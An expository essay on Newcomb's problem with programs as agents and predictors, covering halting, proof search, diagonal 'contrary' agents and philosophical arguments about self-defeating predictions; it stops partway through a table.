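# Choosing against a predictor of one's own choice: time limits, default answers and self-reference

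## Newcomb's problem when both players are programs

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. An agent faces two boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the second box alone, which people call one-boxing, or both boxes, which they call two-boxing. Before the agent chooses, a predictor with an excellent record forecasts the choice. If the forecast is one-boxing, the predictor puts the million in the second box. If the forecast is two-boxing, the predictor leaves that box empty. The agent knows all these rules but can't see into the second box. There are four possible payoffs:

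| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the second box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, came up with the problem in 1960 but never published it, according to *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010). The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), and his *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969) was the first discussion of it in print. Newcomb would have taken one box because he saw no point in fighting a godlike being, but Nozick thought one should take both.

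The case for one-boxing assumes that the predictor is right with probability R, whichever way the agent chooses. One-boxing then brings R × $1,000,000 on average, and two-boxing brings $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. With R at 0.9, that is $900,000 against $101,000. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculates the break-even point as R = 0.5005, so a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough to favor one-boxing. This is the reasoning of evidential decision theory, which rates an act by the results one should expect given that one has done it. One-boxers also point out that the people who took one box are the ones with the million.

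The case for two-boxing is that the predictor has already acted, so nothing the agent does now can change whether the million is in the box. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, suggests imagining that the second box has no back, so a friend behind it can see inside. Whatever the friend sees, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. Causal decision theory generalises this argument by counting only what an act brings about. Nozick defended the point with a parallel case in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), his reply to readers' letters in Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column. A man may have inherited a gene that kills its carriers in their thirties and also inclines them to scholarship. He would prefer an academic career, but choosing one would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick thought it plainly absurd for him to become a baseball player for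 that reason, since his choice of career can't change what he inherited. He admitted, though, that Newcomb's problem is less clear than the gene case.

Nobody has settled whether to take one box or both. A 2020 survey of professional philosophers, reported in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, found 39.0% for two boxes and 31.2% for one. Gardner's readers had leaned the other way. Of the first 148 who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take one box and 37 both. Among the rest, 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four held that the predictor can't exist because assuming that he does leads to a contradiction. Their objection raises a separate question, whether the set-up produces any outcome at all, which one can ask before asking what an agent should do.

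### Seeing the boxes first

The worry gets sharper if the second box is transparent. The agent then looks inside before choosing, and learns from a full box that the predictor forecast one-boxing. Neal traces a closely related problem to the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who in 1978 described an agent who opens the second box, takes whatever is there, and only then decides whether to take the $1,000. Evidential and causal theorists mostly agree that an agent who can see the contents should take both boxes. The agent already knows the contents, so the choice can't be evidence about them.

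But a transparent box also changes the predictor's task, because a revealed prediction, meaning one that the agent learns before choosing, can influence the choice it predicts. The predictor has to know what the agent will take in order to fill the box, but what the agent will take may depend on how the predictor fills it. Either prediction will be correct if the agent always does what was predicted, and neither will be if the agent always does the opposite.

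One repair is to change the predictor's question from "what will this agent take?" to "what would this agent take on seeing a full box?" The predictor then fills the second box only if the answer is that box alone. Suppose an agent would take only the second box if it were full, but both boxes if it were empty. Leaving the box empty for that agent would count as a mistake, even though the agent does go on to take both. The two questions are easy to confuse in ordinary English.

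### The problem as two short programs

When the chooser is human, it is hard to say how the predictor works. Neal argues that prediction from statistical patterns could exceed an accuracy of 0.5005 in real life, but that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the chooser's thoughts. Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), concluded that such a simulation would be detailed enough to count as a second copy of the person. This raises questions about brains, consciousness and free will. Replacing the person with a computer program avoids most of them, because copying a program is trivial.

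Vladimir Slepnev wrote the problem this way in a 2010 post, *What a reduction of "could" could look like*. There are two programs. The agent program, `agent()`, returns 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing. The world program, `world()`, calls the agent program and returns the payoff in dollars. In lightly adapted Python it looks like this:

```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
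    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The world program calls `agent()` twice. The call in the `box2` line is the prediction, and its result determines what goes in the second box. The call in the last line is the choice. Since `agent()` receives no input and contains no randomness, both calls return the same number. If that number is 1, `box2` is 1,000,000 and the payoff is $1,000,000. If it is 2, `box2` is 0 and the payoff is $1,000. No agent program can get $1,001,000 or $0 in this world, because both payoffs require a wrong prediction.

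A two-boxer may complain that this rigs the contest by making the predictor perfect. The complaint has some merit, but the program version mainly changes whose decision we are considering. Yudkowsky observes that all decision theories endorse committing to one box before the predictor's examination. Whoever writes the agent program is in that position, so there is little dispute about which program to submit to this particular world. People still disagree as much as before about what a person should do once the boxes are on the table.

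Treating the agent as a program makes the problem precise. In *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), Vladimir Nesov stressed that a program without inputs has a completely determined output. "What will this agent do?" becomes "What does this program output when a computer runs it?", a mathematical question that has one right answer even if nobody has worked it out, like the billionth digit of pi. The answer may be that the program never outputs anything, which matters a great deal. If the predictor is a program too, then "What would the predictor say about this agent?" is the same kind of question.

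The precision shows up the difference between the two glass-box questions. Give the agent program an input, the amount of money it sees in the second box. The repaired version, in which the predictor asks only about a full box, is then easy to write:

```
def world():
    box2 = 1000000 if agent(1000000) == 1 else 0
    return box2 + (1000 if agent(box2) == 2 else 0)
```

A computer can run this program from top to bottom and reach a definite result, even with a contrary agent that two-boxes on a full box and one-boxes on an empty one. The first line runs the agent on a full box, gets 2 (both boxes), and leaves the box empty. The agent then sees the empty box, takes only that, and earns $0.

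The unrepaired version requires `box2` to be 1,000,000 if `agent(box2) == 1` and 0 otherwise. Because `box2` appears on both sides, this is an equation, and a computer can't simply execute it line by line. Running it requires finding a value of `box2` that satisfies the equation, and for the contrary agent neither 1,000,000 nor 0 does.

### Steps, halting and simulation

The examples so far have assumed that when one program calls another, it gets an answer. A computing step is one elementary operation of a machine, such as reading a symbol or adding two digits. Which operations count as elementary depends on the machine, but for a given machine, every run has a definite number of steps. A program halts if its run ends after finitely many steps. Many programs never halt, such as one whose only instruction tells the computer to go back to the start of that instruction. Watching a run can show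 that a program halts, but watching alone can't show that it never will, because a program that has run for a billion steps might stop at the next one.

Theorists often deal with this by assumption. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study games between programs that read each other's source code. They allow only sets of programs that are "mutually halting", meaning that any program in the set stops and outputs an action when given any program in the set as input. This definition suits their purposes, but it does not by itself provide a way to design a predictor and an agent that belong in such a set.

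Simulation is the most direct way to predict a program. The predictor runs the agent's code step by step and reads the output, as the world program above does by calling `agent()`. If the agent takes a million steps to decide, the simulation takes at least a million too, and if the agent never halts, neither does the predictor.

An agent can also try to simulate the predictor. Slepnev's agent has access to the source code of `world()`, so a programmer could write an agent that begins by working out what is in the second box. To do this, the agent runs the `box2` line, which calls `agent()`. The new copy of the agent also begins by running the `box2` line, which calls `agent()` again, and so on without end. No copy ever reaches the point of choosing, so the box is never filled and no one gets paid. Duclaux and colleagues cite this endless recursion as their reason for concentrating on proofs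 instead of simulation.

The agent in this example needn't be contrary. Its remaining code could be "whatever the box holds, return 1", and the agent would still never reach it. Making the box opaque doesn't help either, since an agent that can compute the prediction doesn't need to see it. The obvious remedy is to make the predictor stop after some number of steps and return a fixed answer, which raises the question of what that answer should be.

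### Proof search and programs that refer to themselves

A predictor can sometimes predict an agent's choice without running the agent. Suppose the agent's code performs a trillion steps of pointless arithmetic, discards the result and returns 1. A simulation has to run all trillion steps, but a person reading the code sees almost at once that it will return 1 and could write a short argument showing why.

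Proof search automates this. It uses a formal system, a fixed list of axioms and rules of inference. One example is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. In such a system, a proof is a finite string of symbols that a computer can check line by line. To look for a proof of "this agent returns 1", a program can check every string up to some length k. The number of such strings may be enormous, but it is finite, so the search always halts. Duclaux and colleagues define their search function to return True if a proof of length at most k exists, and False otherwise.

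If the system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, a result of True guarantees that the agent behaves as the statement claims. A result of False means only that there is no proof within the length limit. The statement may be false, true with a longer proof, or true but unprovable in that system. Simulation can also supply a proof, since the complete record of a run that halts can serve as a proof of what the program outputs, but a proof search may find a shorter one.

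A formal system built for whole numbers can also express claims about programs and about its own proofs, because any text can be encoded as a number. Source code and proofs are both text, so a claim about what a program outputs, or about what can be proved, becomes a claim about numbers. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains how to use Kurt Gödel's method to write a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when some number encodes a valid proof of a given statement. Self-reference is then easy, because a program can take its own source code as input and search for proofs about its own output.

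Slepnev's proposed agent searches for proofs, up to a maximum length, of statements of the form "if `agent()` returns A, then `world()` returns U", and then returns the A that goes with the largest U it found. In Newcomb's problem, it can easily prove from the text of `world()` alone that returning 1 gives 1,000,000 and returning 2 gives 1,000, so it returns 1. The agent halts because its search has a length limit, and it avoids an endless chain of calls because it never has to run the world program. However, the statement about returning 2 concerns an action the agent never takes, and it is hard to say how far an agent can rely on such statements.

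Anyone who poses Newcomb's problem for two programs has to specify which agent programs may play, what the predictor computes about them, how much of the other's code each side can read, and when each has to stop. Nozick could leave these details unspecified. Which rules give every permitted agent exactly one outcome in finite time?

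## How a prediction can contradict itself

A game between an agent and a predictor can fail to produce an outcome in three ways. There may be no prediction that would come true, there may be more than one and no rule for choosing between them, or the calculation of the prediction may never end. These failures have different causes, and a rule that fixes one can leave the others in place, though people tend to call all three "the paradox".

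The rules require a consistent prediction, one that still comes true after it has affected the agent. A weather forecast only has to be right, because it has no effect on the weather, but a published forecast that a bank will fail may frighten depositors into emptying the bank. In mathematical terms, a consistent prediction is a fixed point, a value that a function maps to itself. The function here takes a prediction as input and outputs what the agent does after the predictor has filled the box according to that prediction.

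In the standard problem this function is constant, because the agent doesn't learn the prediction and so acts the same way whatever it is. A constant function has exactly one fixed point. Neal makes it an explicit condition of the problem that participants know everything about the set-up, including the predictor's accuracy, except the prediction. If the agent sees the prediction or works it out, its act can depend on the prediction, and the function may then have no fixed point.

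### Four policies for a glass box

If the second box is transparent, the agent sees whether it is full before choosing. The predictor still fills it exactly when it forecasts one-boxing. The agent can take one box or both in each case, full or empty, so there are four possible policies. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, calls them one-boxer, two-boxer, conformist and rebel.

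To check a forecast against a policy, suppose the forecast, see what it puts in the box, and look up what the policy does with such a box. Take the two-boxer. A forecast of one-boxing fills the box, the agent takes both anyway, and the forecast is false. A forecast of two-boxing leaves the box empty, the agent takes both, and the forecast is true. The same check on all four policies gives this table:

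| Policy | On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Consistent predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | takes one | takes one | one-boxing |
| Two-boxer | takes both | takes both | two-boxing |
| Conformist | takes one | takes both | one-boxing, two-boxing |
| Rebel | takes both | takes one | none |

The one-boxer and the two-boxer ignore what they see, so they do as well as they would with an opaque box, $1,000,000 and $1,000.

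The conformist makes either forecast come true. It gets $1,000,000 if the predictor forecasts one-boxing and $1,000 if the predictor forecasts two-boxing, but the rules don't determine which forecast the predictor makes. The rules are therefore incomplete, though not contradictory. Adding a rule such as "if both forecasts would come true, leave the box empty" would complete them.

The rebel makes either forecast false. It gets $1,001,000 if the box is full and $0 if the box is empty, and these are the only two payoffs that require a wrong prediction. A tie-breaking rule can't help, because there is no tie. Allowing more acts doesn't help either. If there are three acts, and the agent sees something different for each forecast, 8 of the 27 possible policies falsify every forecast.

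When the rebel sees a full box, it takes both boxes, as evidential and causal decision theorists both recommend. When it sees an empty box, it takes only that box and gains nothing by leaving the other $1,000 behind. An agent that can see the boxes and wants only money has no reason to do this. But some agents want other things, and a rule that works only for sensible agents has to define "sensible".

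### Asking about the policy instead of the act

As MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, even a predictor that is allowed occasional errors can't reach its stated accuracy against a rebel. Suppose the box has to be full in 99% of the cases where the agent takes one box, and empty in 99% of the cases where it takes both. The rebel takes one box only when that box is empty, so the box is never full when the rebel takes one box.

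They trace the fault to a circular dependence, in which the prediction depends on the decision and the decision depends on the prediction the agent sees. In a causal diagram, the arrows for these dependences form a loop, which the standard mathematics of such diagrams doesn't allow. They instead make the prediction depend on the agent's decision rule, their term for what the agent would do for each thing it might see. The rule is the same whatever the box holds, so no arrow leads back to it. The familiar remedy, in which the predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing a full box, is a special case.

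With that question, every policy has a definite average payoff, even against a predictor that errs 1% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues calculate $11,000 for the two-boxer and $990,010 for the conformist, which takes one box if the million is there and both if it isn't. The same calculation gives $990,000 for the one-boxer and $10,010 for the rebel.

But the predictor could just as well ask about an empty box. The forum post compares a predictor that tests the agent on a full box with one that tests it on an empty box, and then fills the real box according to the result. If the tests are free of error, the payoffs are:

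| Policy | Predictor tests a full box | Predictor tests an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxer | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Conformist | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Rebel | $0 | $1,001,000 |

The rebel gets nothing under one test and the highest payoff in the game under the other. So the repair gives every policy one outcome, but that outcome depends on which test the rule-writer chose, and the idea of accurate prediction doesn't determine that choice. If the predictor runs both tests, the conformist and the rebel each give two different answers, and in the post the predictor then uses a default.

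### A program that does the opposite

Asking about the policy deals with an agent that looks into the box. It gives no protection against an agent that computes the forecast. Suppose the predictor is a program that takes an agent's source code and returns 1 for one-boxing or 2 for two-boxing. Here is an agent made to defeat it:

```
def contrary():
    forecast = predictor(contrary)
    return 2 if forecast == 1 else 1
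```

The first line runs the predictor on the agent's own source code, and the second returns the other number. Neither program uses randomness, so the agent computes the same answer that the predictor uses to fill the box, and the box can stay opaque. Now assume that the predictor always answers, whatever agent it is given.

1. Since the predictor always answers, `predictor(contrary)` ends and returns 1 or 2.
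2. The agent's first line does nothing except run the predictor, so that line ends too.
3. The second line makes one comparison and returns a number. So the agent halts, and it has made a choice.
4. If the forecast was 1, the agent returns 2. If the forecast was 2, it returns 1.
5. Either way, the predictor's answer about this agent is false.

Logicians call this a diagonal argument. The name comes from Georg Cantor's proof that no list contains every infinite sequence of two symbols. The proof constructs a missing sequence by going down the diagonal of the list and switching each symbol to the other one. The argument applies however the predictor works, whether it simulates the agent, searches for proofs or looks the agent up in a table, as long as the agent can run the predictor to the end with a few steps left over. Designers of proof-searching agents deliberately use the same trick against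 an agent's forecasts of itself.

The repaired question, what the agent would do on seeing a full box, has the same problem here. A contrary agent that sees a full box can compute the answer and then do the opposite.

Things go differently if the predictor works by simulation without any limit on its steps:

```
def predictor(agent):
    return agent()
```

The contrary agent and the predictor call each other without end, like the earlier agent that tried to work out what was in the box, and neither returns a number. The predictor never makes a prediction, so it is never wrong, but the agent never makes a choice either.

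So a predictor cannot meet all three of these conditions: it always answers, it is right about every agent that decides, and agents may compute its answer. It can meet any two. The unlimited simulator meets the last two but doesn't always answer. A predictor that predicts two-boxing for every agent always answers, and any agent can compute its answer, but it is wrong about every one-boxer. A predictor can always answer and be right about every agent that decides only if agents can't compute its answer, for instance because they are allowed too few steps.

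### Endless simulation without ill will

The unlimited simulator also runs forever on agents that don't try to contradict the forecast. An agent that means to one-box whatever the forecast gets stuck in the same way if it computes the forecast first. So does an agent that always does what is forecast, whose only line is `return predictor(conformist)`. Either forecast would be correct for this agent, but the simulator never reaches one.

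If the agent and the predictor each run the other in full, neither can finish. Suppose the agent finished after a million steps. Its run contains a complete run of the predictor, so the predictor takes fewer than a million steps. But the predictor's run contains a complete run of the agent, so the agent takes fewer steps still, which contradicts the assumption that it took a million. The same contradiction follows for any finite number of steps, whatever either side wants. To avoid it, at least one side has to do without a complete run of the other.

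The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies versions where each player submits a program that can read the other programs' code. A natural program for a cooperative player is "simulate the opponent, and cooperate if it cooperates". If two copies of this program played each other, neither would finish, because each would have to simulate the other first.

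Oesterheld's earlier fix was to have the program cooperate immediately with a small probability and otherwise simulate its opponent. If that probability is one in ten, the chain of simulations contains ten programs on average. The last program cooperates without running a simulation, the program that simulated it cooperates in response, and so on back to the first. The fix fails with three players because each program has to simulate two others. With the same probability of one in ten, each program starts 1.8 new simulations on average, so the tree of simulations can grow forever. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program draw its depth at random and then control the random numbers its simulated opponents receive, so that they get a lower depth.

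Stopping early in this way makes the runs finite, but a forecast revealed to a rebel still turns out false, however the predictor arrived at it. Cooper and colleagues also leave the payoffs undefined when programs fail to halt against each other. For more general programs, they add restrictions so that no player can fail to halt on purpose, since a player facing a bad result could otherwise run forever to avoid it.

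A desire for more money can also produce an endless loop. *Breaking Newcomb's Problem with Non-Halting states* (Slimepriestess, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent called Marion who predicts as well as the predictor does. If Marion predicts a full box, she takes both boxes, for $1,001,000. If she predicts an empty one, she takes only that box, hoping that the predictor will have foreseen this and filled it. This is the rebel's policy, but Marion follows it for the money. A full box leads her to take both, so the predictor leaves it empty, but then she takes only that box, so the predictor fills it, and the loop repeats.

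No prediction is consistent with Marion's rule, and the two parties search for one by a method that stops only when it finds one. The post treats this as a case of not halting, but the contradiction would remain even if the predictor had to answer by some fixed step, because Marion could read the answer and make it false.

Slimepriestess fixes this by adding a clause under which Marion takes one box if her reasoning doesn't halt. Marion then collects $1,000,000. A commenter objected that no general method can tell an infinite loop from a very long finite one, though a time-out can serve as an approximation. This loop is easy to spot because the same two forecasts keep repeating. The clause makes Marion stop trying to compute the forecast, so she gives up the chance of an extra $1,000 and becomes predictable.

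### Which assumption has to go

The philosopher Amanda Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, illustrates the conflict with a human chooser. A machine predicts what people will do next with 99% accuracy. One test subject, Bob, defies predictions. If someone tells him he is at least 50% likely to do something, he doesn't do it, and if the probability is lower, he does. The machine is still 99% accurate about Bob as long as he hasn't seen its prediction. Then the researchers ask it what Bob will do after they show him its answer. Giving a probability instead of a definite answer doesn't help, because Bob will act against whatever number he is shown.

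Askell finds two main assumptions behind the puzzle. The first, Prediction, is that some process always gives an accurate forecast of any process. The second, Rebellion, is that some process, when given a forecast of its own behaviour, always does something else. A further assumption, Co-implementation, is that somebody runs the rebellious process with the forecasting process inside it. These three assumptions can't all be true.

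Other puzzles of the same form have different solutions. In the grandfather paradox, a time traveller sets out to kill his own grandfather, and most people conclude that he can't succeed, so they drop Rebellion. The halting problem asks for a program that can tell whether any given program halts, and there we have to drop Prediction. If a program could make these predictions, someone could always write a rebel program that used it as a subroutine.

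Denying Co-implementation is less common. Someone who denies it could claim that the machine breaks down or prints nonsense every time the researchers try to show Bob the answer. Askell finds this unsatisfying because there is usually no independent reason why the two processes could never be implemented together.

The contrary program is the same kind of case as the halting problem. Anyone who has the predictor's code can write the agent by adding two lines, so Rebellion holds and Prediction must be rejected. But Askell's Prediction combines two of the three clashing demands. A process that always gives an accurate forecast must always answer and always be right, and the unlimited simulator shows that a predictor can meet the second demand without the first. When the predictor and the agent are both programs with limits, there may also be an independent reason to reject Co-implementation.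 If the predictor needs a billion steps and the agent has only a million, the agent can't run the predictor. This reason doesn't apply if the box is transparent, because the agent can then see the forecast without computing it.

One could deny Rebellion in Bob's case by saying that he can't act against the forecast. Askell thinks this is defensible when the forecast is his own. Perhaps, between intending and acting, Bob can't help forming an accurate view of what he will do, so he never gets the chance to rebel. The denial is much less plausible when someone else makes the forecast. The remaining option is to accept that nobody can always predict such agents, even with full information about them and no randomness in their choices. Askell doesn't find this very worrying, because the failures occur where the forecast influences the choice it predicts. The philosopher Michael Scriven drew a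 stronger conclusion from a similar chooser, which he used in a paradox against the predictor's existence.

### All programs and one program

A reader commenting on the article *Newcomb's problem* compares the predictor to a solver for the halting problem. The predictor would be an algorithm that forecasts what an arbitrary agent does, and the solver would be one that determines whether an arbitrary machine halts. Since the halting solver can't exist, the reader concludes that the predictor can't either.

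The halting proof uses a version of the contrary program. Suppose a checker could always determine correctly whether a program halts. We could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, loops forever if the answer is "halts", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker can exist. Strachey (1965), in *An impossible program*, a letter to *The Computer Journal*, called the result folklore among programmers and said that he had never seen a proof in print, though Alan Turing had once given him one in a railway carriage. According to *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024), Stephen Kleene had already published the familiar self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis was the first to use the name "halting problem".

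The parallel depends on the word "arbitrary". The proof shows that for every checker there is some program it gets wrong. It doesn't show that all checkers get the same program wrong, which would be false. Any given agent that decides returns either 1 or 2, so either a predictor that always predicts 1 or one that always predicts 2 is right about it.

The contrary agent defeats only the predictor whose code it contains. If that predictor always answers, a second predictor can run the agent to the end and predict its choice correctly, provided that it does not reveal the result. Someone could then write a new agent that does the opposite of whatever the second predictor predicts, but a third predictor could forecast that agent in the same way. However long this continues, some predictor can forecast each new agent.

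This doesn't make every individual agent easy to predict. An agent might search the even numbers above 2 for a number that isn't the sum of two primes, and take one box if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists, is still unresolved, so nobody can say today whether this agent will ever choose. But this is a single mathematical question, and the halting problem doesn't show that it can never be settled.

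A deadline removes even this difficulty. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin remarks in *A Century of Controversy over the Foundations of Mathematics* that the halting question is very easy with a time limit, because running a program for a year shows whether it halts within a year. If every agent has to choose within a million steps, a predictor can run each agent for a million steps and forecast the choices of all those that choose in time, provided that no agent can see the predictor's answer or compute it before the deadline.

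## Whether the contradiction rules the predictor out

A contrary agent defeats any predictor whose forecast it learns in time. Some philosophers conclude that nobody could reliably predict such an agent, however much they knew, and a few conclude that Newcomb's problem itself makes no sense. Others reply that the defeated predictor only lacked computing power, and that one with more would have predicted correctly. The first side has a good case if somebody tells the agent the forecast, and the second does if the agent has to work it out.

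### Scriven's avoider

Michael Scriven set out the argument against the predictor in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), a few years before Nozick published Newcomb's problem. Lewis and Richardson call his two characters the predictor and the avoider in their 1966 reply, *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. The predictor tries to forecast a free choice. The avoider wants above all to avoid being predicted correctly, perhaps because he could lose something if the predictor knows his choice in advance, or just because he dislikes the idea.

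If the predictor announces the forecast, the avoider does something else. He may not need the announcement, because if he knows the same facts and laws as the predictor and calculates as reliably, he can work out the forecast himself and then do something else. Scriven concluded that nobody could predict this choice even in principle. Perfect knowledge and unlimited calculation wouldn't help the predictor, because the avoider could reach any forecast it reached.

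The predictor can't solve the problem by foreseeing the trick and reversing its forecast, though that is many people's first suggestion. Lewis and Richardson, who dispute Scriven's conclusion, explain why. The predictor can reverse itself any number of times and then reflect on the whole series of reversals, but if it ever settles on a final forecast, the avoider duplicates that forecast and does the opposite.

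The argument doesn't rely on chance either, because duplicating the forecast and violating it is supposed to work even in a world without randomness. Scriven also discussed a tactic that does, in which the avoider lets a quantum device choose for him and so becomes as unpredictable as the device.

### An equation with no solution

*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2010) defends a version in which the avoider needn't calculate anything. A predictor has to forecast whether the avoider will choose 0 or 1, for example in a referendum. At a set time, the predictor writes its forecast, P, on a slip of paper. The avoider later performs the action, A. The forecast succeeds if P = A.

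Now suppose that the other party learns what is on the slip and always does the opposite of any forecast it learns. Then A = not-P, and the predictor succeeds only if P = not-P. Neither number satisfies this equation. The other party could be a stubborn person or a program like the contrary agent.

More knowledge doesn't solve the equation. Rummens and Cuypers illustrate this with a predictor that writes 0 by default if it finds no solution. This default determines the action, which will be 1, but the forecast is still false. Everyone who knows the rule, including the predictor, can work this out beforehand, but the predictor can't correct the forecast by writing 1, because the action would then be 0.

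They locate the trouble in the predictor's position. An embedded predictor is part of the universe it predicts, and its forecast is a physical event like any other. An external predictor is an imaginary observer outside the universe. In a deterministic universe, the initial state and the laws fix both what the predictor writes and what the other party does:

- P = g(initial state)
- A = h(initial state)

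The external observer makes a separate forecast, P\*, which must satisfy P\* = A. That gives three equations in three unknowns, which always have a solution. With the default in place, the observer forecasts that the slip will read 0 and the action will be 1. The embedded predictor must satisfy P = A. That also gives three equations, but in only two unknowns. The first two equations already determine both unknowns, so whether P equals A depends on the case.

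Scriven inferred that the available information must imply either a false forecast or none. Rummens and Cuypers answer that it does imply the right forecast, which an external observer could derive. The avoider can't even try to contradict that observer. His rule would have to be A = not-P\*, where A is his action and P\* is the observer's forecast. Since P\* = A, his action would have to be the opposite of itself. The limit applies to predictors inside the world, and the avoider's conduct is as determined as anything else.

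When the action depends on the forecast, the embedded predictor needs a solution of P = f(P), which is the consistent prediction discussed above. Rummens and Cuypers expect such equations to have no solution in general, and they treat the "fatalist" mechanism, which behaves like the conformist, as an exception. But most policies have a consistent prediction. Of the four glass-box policies, only the rebel lacked one, and with n acts the share of policies that lack one is ((n − 1)/n)ⁿ, which is never more than about 37%. Counting policies doesn't show how people behave, though. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that people reject a forecast under particular conditions, such as finding out that the predictor means to manipulate them.

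No predictor stands outside the universe, but one can sometimes come close enough. An astronomer predicting Jupiter's orbit can ignore the gravitational pull that the calculations themselves exert on the planet. Such predictors need something like the "one-way membrane" that the philosopher Karl Popper described, which lets information about the predicted system reach the predictor but lets nothing back. The opaque box in Newcomb's problem provides part of this barrier by hiding the forecast from the agent, as long as the agent can't calculate it.

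### Newcomb's problem as a liar sentence

A few philosophers think that even the opaque box can't save Newcomb's problem. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, compares the problem to the liar paradox, the sentence "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. He writes the chooser's situation as two statements:

- I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts.
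- The demon predicts whatever I choose.

Substituting the second into the first gives "I choose the opposite of whatever I choose". Slezak concludes that there is no right choice and that the long dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers rests on an illusion.

The comparison fits one familiar line of thought well. A chooser resolves to take one box, so that the demon will fill it, but plans to switch to both at the last moment. The demon forecasts the final choice, so it will have foreseen the switch. Slezak describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma against oneself, with the demon as a mirror. This is a good account of why people keep trying to outwit the demon and failing.

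His first statement, however, isn't one of the rules of Newcomb's problem. Under those rules, the chooser wants money and doesn't know the forecast, whereas the formula describes a rebel who knows it. If the statement is instead "I take both boxes", the demon predicts two-boxing, the chooser gets $1,000, and there is no contradiction. The chooser who planned to switch at the last moment also ends up with both boxes and $1,000, so even his bad plan has an outcome.

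Slezak supplies evidence against his own reading by proposing a laboratory version of the problem. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the brain activity that precedes a conscious decision by about 400 milliseconds, and a computer fills or empties the box on that basis. He thinks this would present a subject with exactly the same choice problem. It is doubtful whether brain recordings would predict choices well enough, but if they did, people could carry out the rules and each subject would receive a definite amount of money, so the rules can't contradict themselves.

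Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, object instead to the description of the problem. If you face the two boxes with no belief that their contents depend on a prediction, you should obviously take both, and there is no puzzle. So the problem requires you to believe that the predictor has forecast how many boxes you will take. That belief must specify the circumstances in which you will take them, namely those in which you believe that the predictor has forecast how many boxes you will take. This specification ends in the same phrase, so it needs the same specification again. The regress would stop if you believed simply that the predictor had forecast two, but then you would believe that the second box is empty, and taking both would be trivially right. If nothing stops the regress, the description is infinitely long, and nobody can understand it.

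They also consider the problem without a predictor, where you need only think the million likely if you take one box and unlikely if you take both. They find the regress there too. If you are rational, you give one-boxing a probability of zero unless you accept these conditional probabilities. But a probability conditional on one-boxing is undefined if one-boxing has probability zero, so you can accept the conditional probabilities only if you already give one-boxing some chance.

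The best reply to the regress is that a description can pick out a choice without spelling out everything the chooser believes about it. "The choice you will make at this table at noon" identifies the choice in ten words. You can believe that someone has forecast that choice, and the belief can help lead you to make it, without the phrase getting any longer. In the program version, the text of `world()` mentions `agent()`, and the agent may contain the text of `world()`, yet both texts are a few lines long. They become infinite only if you keep replacing each name with the code it stands for. An agent that tries to choose by making those replacements is using a faulty method and will never finish, as the earlier examples of endless simulation showed.

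The second regress shows that accepting the probabilities and taking one-boxing seriously go together, but not that a chooser can't do both at once. Maitzen and Wilson also accept that their argument makes a single round of the prisoner's dilemma incomprehensible. This counts strongly against the argument, because people understand that game well enough to play it.

Like Slezak, they appeal to the liar sentence, but they use it to make the opposite point. On the view they mention, the liar sentence and Newcomb's problem both look meaningful but aren't. Slezak replies that the liar sentence causes trouble only because it is perfectly meaningful. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, defends the legitimacy of Newcomb's problem against both readings.

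### Budgets that can't both be enough

Lewis and Richardson accept that the avoider wins if he learns the forecast, but they deny that Scriven has shown that he can learn it. The argument shows something about prediction in principle only if the predictor has perfect knowledge and perfect reliability and can do enough calculation to reach its forecast. The avoider must meet the same requirements to duplicate the forecast. Scriven stated these requirements for the avoider but not for the predictor, so he never asked whether both could meet them at once.

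Both parties can have the knowledge and reliability they need, but they may not both be able to do enough calculation. The avoider's calculation is part of what the predictor has to forecast, so how much the predictor needs to calculate depends on how much the avoider does. How much the avoider needs depends in turn on how much the predictor does. Lewis and Richardson call these two dependences requirement functions. Scriven's argument works only if some pair of amounts of calculation lets each party finish against the other. Lewis and Richardson call this assumption the Compatibility Premise.

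Suppose the predictor needs the avoider's steps plus 10, and the avoider needs the predictor's steps plus 10. Write p for the predictor's budget and a for the avoider's. The predictor finishes if p ≥ a + 10, and the avoider finishes if a ≥ p + 10. If both held, p would be at least p + 20, which is impossible. So no pair of budgets is enough for both:

| Predictor's budget | Avoider's budget | Predictor needs | Avoider needs | What happens |
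|---|---|---|---|---|
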